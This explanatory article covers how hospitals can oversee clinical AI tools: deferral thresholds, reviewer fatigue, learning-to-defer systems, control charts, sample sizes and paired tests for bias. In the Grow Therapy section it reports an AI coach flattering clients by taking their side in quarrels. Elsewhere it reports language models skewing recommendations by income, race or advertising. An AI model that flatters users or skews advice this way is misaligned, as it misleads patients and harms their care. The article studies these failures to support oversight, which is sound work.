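One tool may need several cut-offs, because some of its mistakes are more serious than others. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) applies this idea to software that predicts when the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. The paper counts a missed warm day as 100 times as bad as having an expert review a prediction, and a false alarm as three times as bad. If the expert is always right, a prediction that the water is safe should go to review when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, and a prediction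 of danger when that chance exceeds 33%. By the same logic, a hospital should review advice against a brain scan at a much lower chance of error than advice to have one.

Very low cut-offs are hard to apply because the software has to estimate small probabilities accurately. Yu and colleagues built an estimator from six kinds of warning signal, and it ranked errors slightly better than the model's own confidence did. But using it created a greater burden, equivalent to 0.567 reviews a day, compared with 0.416 for a simple rule based on the model's confidence. This was partly because it sent 44% of days to an expert, while the simple rule sent 31%. A hospital should therefore try the simple rule first.

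Review can also make decisions worse. Yu and colleagues show that it improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the software on the flagged cases. In their test, the reviewer needed to be about 93% accurate on those cases. A hospital can't assume that a person who is more accurate than the software overall is also more accurate on them.

### Why the catch rate falls as the queue grows

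The rule treats c as fixed, but c depends partly on how rare faulty cases are. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Cancer remained rare, at about 1% of cases, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work. The radiologists knew that the second session was an experiment, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. But if being tested made them more careful, that is another reason to expect misses in routine work.

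Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed about 1.3 million reminders to 112 primary care clinicians. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower likelihood that the clinician would accept a given reminder. For example, if clinicians accepted 20% of reminders at one level, they would accept 14% with one more per visit and about 10% with two more. Acceptance also fell when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient, but it did not fall with the number of patients a clinician saw. This suggests that a hospital should avoid flagging the same recommendation twice, and should limit the number of flags per patient as well as the total.

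Reviewers may become more alert after finding an error, but not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people checking an AI agent's work fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came right after a visible failure. When one correct task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The samples were small and the work was not medical.

One remedy is to plant known faults in the queue. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a rare letter T among Ls, and they found more of the real Ts when the researchers mixed in extra ones and pointed them out afterwards. The benefit depended on the planted targets resembling the real ones, so planted dosing errors may do little to help a reviewer spot needless scans. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve detection over having two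 people screen. Planted cases are still useful for measuring c, because the hospital knows which ones are faulty and can count how many the reviewer caught, as Evans and colleagues did. The hospital must also stop planted cases from reaching a real patient's treatment.

#### Busy reviewers and higher cut-offs

Congestion also raises the cut-off, because each minute spent on one case delays the others. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) derive a version of the cost rule in which the cut-off equals the cost of reviewer time divided by the product of review's effectiveness and the loss from an uncaught error. In one numerical example, making risky outputs more common, with everything else unchanged, increased congestion and raised the best cut-off from about 11% to 33%. Reviewers would then skip a case with a 30% chance of error, which they would have checked before.

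This is a mathematical model, not a study of real reviewers. Still, a hospital that keeps its official cut-off unchanged through a winter surge should expect its reviewers to skim, which informally raises the cut-off. It would do better to add staff for the surge or raise the cut-off openly, so that it knows which cases went unread.

### One week with 1,000 recommendations

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI tool makes 1,000 recommendations a week and 50 are faulty. The price, deviation and financial triggers together flag 120, of which 30 are faulty, and a pharmacist catches 40% of those 30 faulty recommendations.

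| | Recommendations | Faulty | Corrected | Faulty and uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Not flagged | 880 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 12 | 38 |

Review corrects 12 of the 50 faults, or 24%. The triggers and the pharmacist each account for about half of the 38 uncorrected faults, so the hospital could gain as much by giving her more time per case as by improving the software.

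At the costs given earlier, reviewing the flagged cases is worthwhile. A quarter of them are faulty, so each $30 review prevents $200 of harm on average. About 2.3% of the other 880 cases are faulty, so reviewing one would prevent only about $18 of harm on average.

Reading all 1,000 cases would correct more faults only if the pharmacist's catch rate stayed above 24%. Rarity alone might not push it that low. In Evans's study, the share of cancers found fell by only about a fifth, and a similar fall here would leave her at 32%, with 16 corrections. Time is the larger problem. The 120 reviews take 20 hours at ten minutes each, and covering 1,000 cases in the same 20 hours would leave her 72 seconds for each.

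She also needs more than the 20 hours a week that the reviews take, because cases arrive unevenly. Bartolucci and Vivo use a standard formula from queueing theory in which the average wait depends on u, the share of her available time spent on reviews. If review times vary widely, with a standard deviation equal to their average, the average wait is u ÷ (1 − u) times the average length of a review. With 21 hours a week set aside, u is about 95% and a case waits an average of three hours and 20 minutes of working time. With 25 hours, u is 80% and the average wait falls to 40 minutes.

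If the pharmacist has time for only 60 cases, she should choose those with the highest expected saving, which here is p × h × c minus r, rather than those most likely to be faulty. Yu and colleagues rank cases this way, so a 3% chance of a $20,000 injury comes well ahead of a 30% chance of a wasted $200 test. Yu and colleagues also prove that returns diminish, so the first 60 reviews save more than the next 60. Their proof assumes that reviewing one case doesn't affect how well the reviewer handles another. If the reviewer tires, returns would diminish faster.

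### Checking the recommendations that no trigger flagged

The hospital in this example would not know that 20 of the 880 unflagged recommendations were faulty, but it could estimate the number by reviewing a random sample. A sample of 100 would contain about two of the 20 faults on average, but about one sample in ten would contain none. Finding no faults in the sample is therefore only weak evidence that few were missed. Even if 24 of the 880 were faulty, a sample of 100 would miss all of them about one time in twenty.

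The person who reads the sample can also miss faults. If she caught only 40% of them, she would find nothing in about four weeks out of ten. The sample therefore needs a more careful reading than the flagged cases get, for example by two people working independently. However, reading 100 extra cases at ten minutes each would nearly double the weekly workload. A hospital could instead read 25 a week and judge the results monthly, but it would learn about problems later.

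Reading every examination that AI tags as normal can take many hours for each cancer found, as breast screening in Germany shows. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied 260,739 women whose radiologists used an AI tool, in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The tool tagged 154,891 examinations as normal, and radiologists read them anyway, finding 20 cancers. At an average of 39 seconds each, reading them all once takes about 1,700 hours, or 84 hours per cancer found.

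The same tool also alerted radiologists who had judged an examination normal when the AI found it highly suspicious. They saw 2,233 of these alerts, accepted 1,077 and as a result found 204 cancers. At the median time of 99 seconds per alert, that is about 18 minutes of reading per cancer found. The second radiologist who reads every German mammogram might have found some of these cancers anyway.

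The "normal" tag may have made radiologists less careful. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 on those the software left unclassified. In the comparison group, where nobody saw the tag, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software would have tagged normal, nearly twice the rate in the group that saw the tag. Part of the gap may be due to chance or to radiologists choosing when to use the tool. Still, reviewers who check a random sample of unflagged recommendations should not know that the software passed them.

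### Lower the cut-off or add a trigger?

A hospital has to judge a change in its cut-off by the cases the change adds, not by the average of the whole queue. Suppose the hospital in the example lowered the cut-off on its deviation trigger to find more of the 20 missed faults. This would flag 80 more cases, two of them faulty. Only 2.5% of the added cases would be faulty, below the 3.75% needed to justify review, so they would not be worth reviewing. The enlarged queue of 200 would still be well above that level on average, with 32 faults, or 16%.

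A new trigger might do better. For example, a rule that flags a drug recommendation when the patient's kidney results have changed since the tool made it might add 25 cases for review, five of them with faulty recommendations. If 20% of the added cases are faulty, reviewing them is well worth the time.

The random sample helps the hospital choose between lowering the cut-off and adding a new rule. If the faulty recommendations it finds have deviation scores just under the cut-off, lowering the cut-off is the natural response. If they are inexpensive, typical recommendations with no financial connection, the existing triggers would have to flag nearly everything to catch them, so the hospital needs a rule based on something else.

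When triggers overlap, it is harder to judge how much each one contributes. Suppose the price trigger flags 40 of the 120 cases and eight of those are faulty, which looks like a respectable 20%. If the other two triggers already flag 20 of the 40, including seven of the faulty ones, the price trigger catches only one more fault in 20 extra reviews. That 5% rate is barely enough to justify it. A hospital should therefore record every trigger that a case sets off, not just the first. It should also collect several months of data before dropping a trigger, since one fault a week is too few to judge by.

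Cases that set off two triggers may deserve to be reviewed first if the records show that they are faulty more often. But a new cancer drug is both expensive and rarely prescribed, so it can set off the price and deviation triggers for every patient who properly receives it.

Whichever change the hospital makes, it should choose the cut-off on one set of past cases and test it on another. Under the rules in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which concerns the automatic reading of financial papers, a system does not qualify to act alone if no cut-off keeps errors within the agreed limit at the available review capacity, and nobody should relax the cut-off after seeing the test errors. The paper also recommends counting how often reviewers change correct outputs, a part of r that hospitals rarely measure.

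A threshold that worked on past records may fail on new patients. When 12 British screening sites ran Google's mammography AI alongside normal work, the cases differed enough from the earlier data that the threshold had to be recalibrated, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

### Grow Therapy's 352,649 conversations

The fullest account of this kind of review at scale comes from Grow Therapy, a mental health company that connects patients with more than 25,000 clinicians and offers an AI coach for use between therapy sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company oversaw 352,649 conversations over about ten months.

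Before launch, clinicians set the coach's limits: it is allowed to help clients practice skills, but not to diagnose, recommend drugs or handle a crisis. A second language model checks every message for signs of danger such as suicidal thoughts. If it finds a serious concern, it pauses the conversation, shows crisis resources and notifies the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access.

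Afterwards, another model scores every conversation for qualities such as empathy and safety, and clinicians read a subset. Safety events get priority, and low-scoring or unusually long conversations are more likely to be selected. The clinicians also read a random sample of unflagged conversations as a baseline.

Reviewers confirmed low quality about four times as often in flagged conversations as in unflagged ones. The share of low-quality conversations that the software caught also depends on how many conversations it flagged, which the paper does not report. If it flagged 10%, it would have caught only about 31% of the low-quality ones, regardless of how common they were. In the invented week above, faults were 11 times as common among the flagged cases, and the triggers still missed 20 of the 50.

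The reviewers noticed that the safety model was unnecessarily sending clients with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources, so the company adjusted the threshold. Scult and colleagues report fewer needless interruptions afterwards and no loss in detecting real danger, but give no figures for either. Clinicians also saw that the coach tended to take the client's side in quarrels with other people. The company traced this partly to how much of the earlier conversation the coach could draw on, and reduced that amount. An automated score improved afterwards.

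That second discovery is encouraging because reviewers recognized a tendency that ran through many conversations. But flattery, unlike the tilt toward drug A, is visible in a single transcript.

Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, a fourth advises the company and the fifth is collaborating with it on research. They had no comparison group, so their account cannot show that clients were safer than they would have been under a different review system. Scult and colleagues also do not say how many conversations clinicians read, so nobody else can calculate how many were read for each problem found.

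### Software that learns when to defer

A hospital can also train software to decide which cases a person should handle, an approach called learning to defer. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes two linked models, one that makes a prediction and one that chooses between that prediction and the expert. Unlike an ordinary confidence cut-off, which depends only on how likely the AI is to be wrong, learning to defer also takes into account how likely the expert is to be right, so it can leave a doubtful case to the AI when the expert is likely to do worse.

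*Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020) describes an early medical example, an algorithm that could choose an antibiotic or leave the choice to the doctor. As the share of cases it left to doctors rose above 40%, its advantage over them on the remaining cases widened, because it had learned to act where doctors' choices were poorest.

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens et al., 2022) describes CoDoC, the best-known system, which Google researchers designed to work with an existing diagnostic tool without altering it. CoDoC uses past cases to estimate whether the tool or the clinicians were more often right at the confidence score the tool gives an image. On records from British breast screening, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual two readers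 while finding as many cancers, and cut the clinicians' reading by 66%. For tuberculosis, it improved on three of five commercial tools, and no rule based on the confidence score could have significantly helped the other two.

The problem Dvijotham and colleagues describe in choosing a cut-off applies to any hospital. With few confirmed cancers to learn from, many cut-offs perform equally well on past cases, and some of them will do badly on new ones. They dealt with this by smoothing their estimates across neighbouring scores, but they also had 12,169 examinations, including 243 cancers, to train on. A hospital that has confirmed a dozen faulty recommendations has much less data.

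CoDoC was tested on old records, so no clinician worked with it. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays. Assigning each case to either the AI or a radiologist was about 92% accurate, no better than using either alone. When the software could also send a case to a radiologist with the AI's suggestion, accuracy rose to 97.5%, and 38% of cases went to a person. The radiologists had read different images, so the researchers combined their readings into one hypothetical reader. A hospital would have to learn each reviewer's strengths from fewer cases.

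The strongest evidence for sending cases to people by score comes from a Swedish trial that used a simple rule and found more cancers with AI-supported reading. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, so every mammogram was still read by a person, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that cancers appearing between screenings, which are often ones that readers missed, numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the result was enough to show that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the cut-off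 alone may not explain the results.

All of these screening systems depended on a later test, such as a biopsy, to establish who was right. Many treatment recommendations have no such test because several choices are acceptable. If a tool recommends blood-pressure drug A to a patient who would do equally well on drug B, the chance of a fault is zero, so no threshold above zero will send the recommendation to a reviewer, whether a hospital chose the threshold or software learned it.

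## How can an organisation find a bias that no single case shows?

An organisation can find a bias like the one toward blood-pressure drug A by counting what the tool recommends for many patients. It can also give the tool test cases, change one detail and see whether the recommendation changes. Neither method requires anyone to decide whether a particular recommendation was right.

### Counting what the tool recommends

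The hospital needs a log of every recommendation, including those in which the tool advised doing nothing. Each entry should record the date, the tool's version, the product or test, the site, the clinician, the patient's group and what the clinician finally ordered. Software can count every entry, whereas people have time to read only a random sample of the unflagged cases.

Comparing a tool's recommendations with past prescribing is simple for interchangeable drugs, because medical need does not affect the choice. If doctors prescribed drug A to 50% of eligible patients before the tool arrived and the tool recommends it for 70%, something other than medical need caused the increase. Comparing sites helps to locate the cause. If only one of ten clinics using the tool has the 70% rate, the hospital should check that clinic's settings, and if all ten have it, the hospital should check the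 tool.

Comparisons between groups of patients have to take account of need. Suppose a tool recommends brain scans for 80% of headache patients with warning signs, such as sudden onset, and 10% of those without, whatever their sex. If 300 of 1,000 men and 100 of 1,000 women have warning signs, the tool will recommend scans for 310 men and 170 women. This gap could look like bias against women, though it comes only from the difference in warning signs. The hospital should therefore compare men with women among patients who have warning signs, and again among those who do not.

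When need depends on many factors, a statistical model can estimate how likely each patient should be to get a scan, and the hospital can compare the expected number of scans with the actual number. The measure of need must be sound. If a hospital had adjusted for past spending when it checked the care-management algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, the bias against Black patients would not have shown in the results.

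### Reading a control chart

A single comparison can miss a later change, for example after a software update. Hospitals already use control charts to track infections and surgical complications over time, and *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) proposes using them for clinical AI.

A control chart can plot a rate week by week around a centre line, usually the average. It has control limits above and below that line, usually three standard deviations away, and almost all the points from a stable process fall between them. Suppose 100 patients a week are eligible for drug A or B and the tool usually recommends A for half of them. The standard deviation is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100), or 5 percentage points, so the limits are 35% and 65%. The organisation would look for an explanation if the rate reached 68% one week, but not if it reached 60%.

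Mohammed's *Statistical Process Control* lists other warning signs that catch smaller changes, including eight points in a row on one side of the centre line and six in a row rising or falling. If an update raised the true rate for drug A from 50% to 58%, any one week would have only about a 6% chance of crossing the upper limit but about a 94% chance of being above the centre line. There is nearly a 60% chance that all of the first eight weeks would be above it. The Australian Clinical Excellence Commission's *Statistical process control chart* uses shorter runs of seven points on one side or five rising or falling, which give earlier warnings but more false alarms.

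Reliable limits need about 20 to 25 points, or roughly five months of weekly data. Mohammed suggests using a simpler chart with only a median line until then, and treating six consecutive points on one side of the line as a warning.

An ordinary control chart detects change, so it can miss a bias that was present from the start. If the tool has recommended drug A to 70% of patients since it was installed, the centre line will be at 70% and the chart will look stable. A cumulative sum chart avoids this if the hospital chooses the target itself, such as the 50% rate from before the tool. The chart adds up each departure from the target, so after 100 patients the total would be about 20 above zero, while chance alone would rarely take it past 10.

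Surgeons already use charts like this. Mohammed describes a Scottish program that sends each of about 300 orthopedic surgeons a report every three months. A surgeon's line rises after a complication and falls after an operation without one, adjusted for each patient's risk. A hospital could chart a tool the same way, with the line rising whenever the tool recommends drug A more often than the patients' needs would predict.

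### How many cases it takes

Whether a comparison can detect a bias depends on the size of the gap. A standard formula gives the number of cases needed in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The figure 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none (5% significance) and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power).

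In the advertising study, models chose a drug 47.6% of the time with its advertisement and 35.0% without it. At these rates, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.477 ÷ 0.0159, or about 240 cases in each group. If the advertisement had raised the rate only to 38%, each group would need 7.85 × 0.463 ÷ 0.0009, or about 4,000 cases. That gap is about a quarter as large but takes roughly 17 times as many cases to detect, because the formula divides by the square of the gap.

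| Rates to tell apart | Cases in each group | Clinic with 40 eligible patients a month | Hospital group with 2,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47.6% and 35.0% | About 240 | 12 months | About a week |
| 38% and 35% | About 4,000 | More than 16 years | 4 months |

These times apply when patients are split evenly between the two groups. If one group makes up only 5% of patients, detecting the three-point gap requires more than 2,000 patients from that group, and so more than 40,000 in all.

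A small clinic therefore cannot expect to find a modest bias in its own records, however carefully its staff look, though it could find a very large one within a year. The three-percentage-point bias still matters, because in a tool that makes 100,000 such recommendations a year it would change the drug for 3,000 patients.

### Paired tests

A paired test avoids the problem of having too few patients. The clinic takes old cases with the identifying details removed, runs two versions of each through the tool with a single difference between them, and compares the answers. The difference might be an advertisement, the patient's income or the order in which the drugs are listed. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so each version needs several runs. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, which tested Chinese language models, ran every version 25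 times.

Pairing also reduces the number of cases needed, because each case is compared with itself. Suppose an advertisement moves the tool toward drug A in 4% of cases and away from it in 1%, which raises A's share from 35% to 38%. Detecting this would take about 430 pairs, compared with 4,000 cases in each group without pairing. The pairs have to come from 430 different cases, because running ten cases 43 times each would mainly show how the tool handles those ten.

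If the tool learned its preference from its training text, there is no advertisement to remove. The clinic could instead replace the drugs' names with neutral labels and keep their descriptions. If the preference for A disappears, the tool was responding to the name, not the drug's properties.

An organisation can also learn something by counting the answers to standard cases, without changing any details. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) did this for mental health treatment, using 35,055 open-ended answers from language models. In the typical case, the most popular psychotherapy appeared in 84% of answers. Among procedures, magnetic stimulation of the brain was the most recommended in 13 of 17 cases. Counts like these show which preferences an organisation should compare with the evidence. They don't show bias, because a strong favourite may be the treatment with the best evidence.

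#### Same symptoms, different income

The largest paired test of this kind varied patients' backgrounds while keeping the medical details of each case identical. Mahmud Omar, who later led the advertising study, and colleagues published it in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025).

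The models recommended advanced tests such as CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and advised no further testing more often for low-income ones. The later review *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that the models more often sent patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments. The patterns appeared in all nine models and remained after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

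An organisation can test for bias by giving the AI the same patient's chart with a higher income and comparing the two recommendations. In real care, a doctor who reviews a recommendation against a scan never sees that second chart, so they can't make the comparison.

The 1.7 million outputs make the study look more precise than it is, because they all come from 1,000 cases. Each model produced about six outputs per version of a case. Mount Sinai also calls the results a snapshot, and models from early 2025 are now old.

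Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same child, different risk*, asked seven chatbots which of two 10-year-olds had the higher risk of obesity. When the children differed only in household income, the chatbots chose the low-income child in 40 of 42 decisions. This result is harder to interpret than the scans, because obesity is more common among poorer children. The chatbots' choices may have reflected this difference between populations, although it would still be unfair to treat an individual child as high-risk on that basis alone.

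#### Small gaps between groups, large effects from the options

*Beyond Binary Audits* (Roy, Yu and Hernandez-Boussard, November 2026), an audit of opioid prescribing, produced a different result. It tested four language models on ten descriptions of patients recovering from surgery, each in eight versions covering four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes. The models decided whether to prescribe an opioid and, if so, for how long. An expert had judged a one-week supply right for every patient.

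Earlier audits mainly tested whether a model refused pain relief to some groups more than others. That test no longer revealed anything, because all four models prescribed to nearly everyone. Their choice of supply length was much less stable. When the options were one week and four, GPT-5.4 chose one week 86% of the time. When Roy and colleagues added "two weeks" and "none of the above" without changing the patients, the figure fell to 59%. The average drop across the four models was 21 percentage points, or 14 when the models also received passages from pain-management guidelines. With those passages, GPT-5.4's figure did not drop at all.

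Differences between patient groups were small by comparison. Roy and colleagues added medical histories to the cases and tested each model with and without guidelines. Of the eight combinations, only the older Llama 3.1 model without guidelines showed a statistically significant difference between groups.

The "small" gaps for the GPT models were at most 10 percentage points, but a 10-point gap would be close to the 12.6-point effect of advertising. In one comparison, GPT-4.1-mini moved to a longer supply for 40% of White patients and 30% of the others. The researchers could not distinguish this from chance, but they had only 20 prompts for each racial or ethnic group. By the formula above, telling 40% from 30% would take about 350 unrelated cases in each group. The audit also used only ten patients and ran each prompt once, so it is weak evidence that the models treat groups equally.

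Changing the options on an order screen can change what the tool recommends. If a hospital adds a two-week choice to its opioid menu, the tool may lengthen prescriptions for every patient group. Comparing groups would not reveal this, because their prescriptions would all lengthen together. The hospital would have to compare prescriptions from before and after the menu change, or run the same cases through both menus. The audit recommends varying the answer format as well as the patient's identity.

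### How these methods can mislead

A hospital that tests for enough biases will get some false positives. If it compares 20 drugs across five patient groups, it makes 100 comparisons, and at 5% significance about five will look like bias by chance. It could divide the 5% threshold by 100, but each comparison would then need about 2.4 times as many cases. For a large organisation it is usually easier to treat the first result as a suspicion and repeat the comparison on new data, since a chance finding will rarely appear twice. Control charts have the same problem. With limits at three standard deviations, 100 charts updated weekly will produce about 14 false alarms a year just from single points outside the limits.

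Fixed alert levels are risky for small organisations. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI*, written for small and medium-sized enterprises, gives the example of an alert when a tool's accuracy differs between groups by more than 10%. If the tool is right 90% of the time for everyone and a clinic checks 50 cases from each of two groups every month, chance alone would set off the alert in about one month out of 15. A real gap of five percentage points would usually not set it off.

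Whether an organisation finds a bias also depends on how it measures it. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) followed models that predicted complications after surgery in the US veterans' health system, using data from about 1.7 million operations. Over ten years, the pneumonia model's accuracy gap between men and women widened, while its calibration gap (the difference in how well predicted risks matched actual rates) narrowed. An organisation that chooses its measure after seeing the data could report either result, so it should choose beforehand.

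Paired tests can mislead because test cases differ from real ones. TechTarget reports that half of the *Nature Medicine* cases were synthetic. The descriptions also stated the patient's background, while in a real record the only clue to income may be an address or type of insurance. The effect in practice could be smaller or larger than in the test. Wang and colleagues used the chatbots' public web pages because parents and clinicians would do the same. A hospital should likewise test the product as installed, since the vendor's instructions and the hospital's own menus can change the answers.

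Comparisons of real patients need data that may not exist. Many records lack a patient's race or income, and the gaps may be largest for the groups a hospital most needs to check. Davis and colleagues had data on 1.7 million operations, but by race they could compare only Black and White patients, because the other groups became too small once they divided the data by quarter. In a paired test, the tester assigns the patient's group, so the test can cover groups too small to study in the records. However, it can't show how often the tool is used for such patients or what happens to them.

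### Who should do the monitoring?

The vendor has the most data, because it can combine records from all its customers, but it also has the strongest reason not to find a bias. For example, the records company Practice Fusion took money from a drug company for an opioid alert. In 2016 it measured the effect and told the drug company that the project was working and shifting prescriptions to the drug company's opioids, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020). RACmonitor's *EHR vendor Settles Landmark Case Alleging Acceptance of Kickbacks from Pharma Company* notes that doctors who received the alert prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. A clinic with three doctors had almost no chance of seeing this bias.

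A hospital can choose its own measures and has no reason to protect the vendor, but it sees only its own patients. It may also be unwilling to publicize a bias that comes from its own rebates. An insurer sees claims from many clinics, but a claim shows what the doctor ordered, not what the tool recommended. Insurers also gain from cheaper care, so they are more likely to look for over-treatment than under-treatment.

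Feng and colleagues expect hospitals and vendors to share the work of monitoring. They argue that an independent body should do the monitoring at national level, even if the vendor helps to design it, and suggest adapting the system the FDA uses to watch for harm from drugs. They also want regulators to be able to suspend a tool's license. Regulators could not do this to a general-purpose chatbot that doctors use but that has no medical license.

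Small clinics see too few cases to detect modest biases alone, so somebody has to combine their records. A clinic could ask its vendor to send the logs to an independent group, such as a university or a professional association, and to publish paired tests after every update. It could also test a few hundred pairs of its own, which would cost little if the vendor allows automated access. A regulator could require vendors to share the logs and publish the tests, which would help clinics that are too small to bargain.

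### What should follow a finding?

After a warning, the organisation has to check whether the pattern is real and look for its cause. It can repeat the comparison on new data, check whether the change began with an update, an advertising campaign or a new menu, and run a paired test on the suspected cause. If the rate for drug A rose because the pharmacy ran short of drug B, the organisation does not need to make a correction.

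If the bias could harm patients, the organisation may have to suspend the tool before it finds the cause. Davis and colleagues mention a sepsis model that produced 43% more alerts early in the pandemic and was temporarily switched off. A rise in alerts is easy to see, but there is less agreement about whether and when to pause a tool because its fairness has changed. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* lists this among the problems that researchers and policymakers still have to resolve.

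If the organisation suspends the whole tool, patients lose whatever it does well, and doctors return to habits that may be just as biased. The organisation could instead switch off only the affected recommendations. For the scans, clinicians would decide on imaging without the tool's advice but still use it for other decisions. The organisation should agree in advance on how large a gap will lead to suspension and who can order it, so that nobody has to negotiate this with the vendor during an incident.

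The correction depends on the cause. The hospital might remove advertising from the text that the tool reads, change a menu, or apply a rule that patients receive the cheapest equivalent drug. If the fault is in the model, the vendor may have to retrain it. The organisation should then repeat the original test and compare the groups again, because overall performance can improve while a gap between groups remains. In the veterans' data, updates to the pneumonia model improved accuracy for both Black and White patients but did not close the gap that had opened between them.

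Patients who have already received biased advice may need their cases reviewed. If the tool chose between equivalent drugs, no patient was treated wrongly and there is little reason to reopen the charts, though the hospital may want to recover any extra money it spent. A review matters more if some patients were under-treated. Suppose the tool recommended scans to 200 of 1,000 high-income patients and 140 of 1,000 low-income patients with the same needs. About 60 low-income patients probably missed a scan that a richer patient would have been offered, but the hospital can't tell from these totals which of the 860 patients without a recommendation they are. Reading all 860 charts at ten minutes each would take about 143 hours, so the hospital could begin with the patients who had the most worrying symptoms or who have since returned. It should also consider whether the extra scans for high-income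 patients were needed, since the right rate may have been 14%.

This work is large but finite, and it follows from a specific finding. An analyst can examine the rates each month, and a single correction can change thousands of later recommendations. A pharmacist who receives a flagged prescription for drug A then only has to check that it is safe and suitable for her patient.
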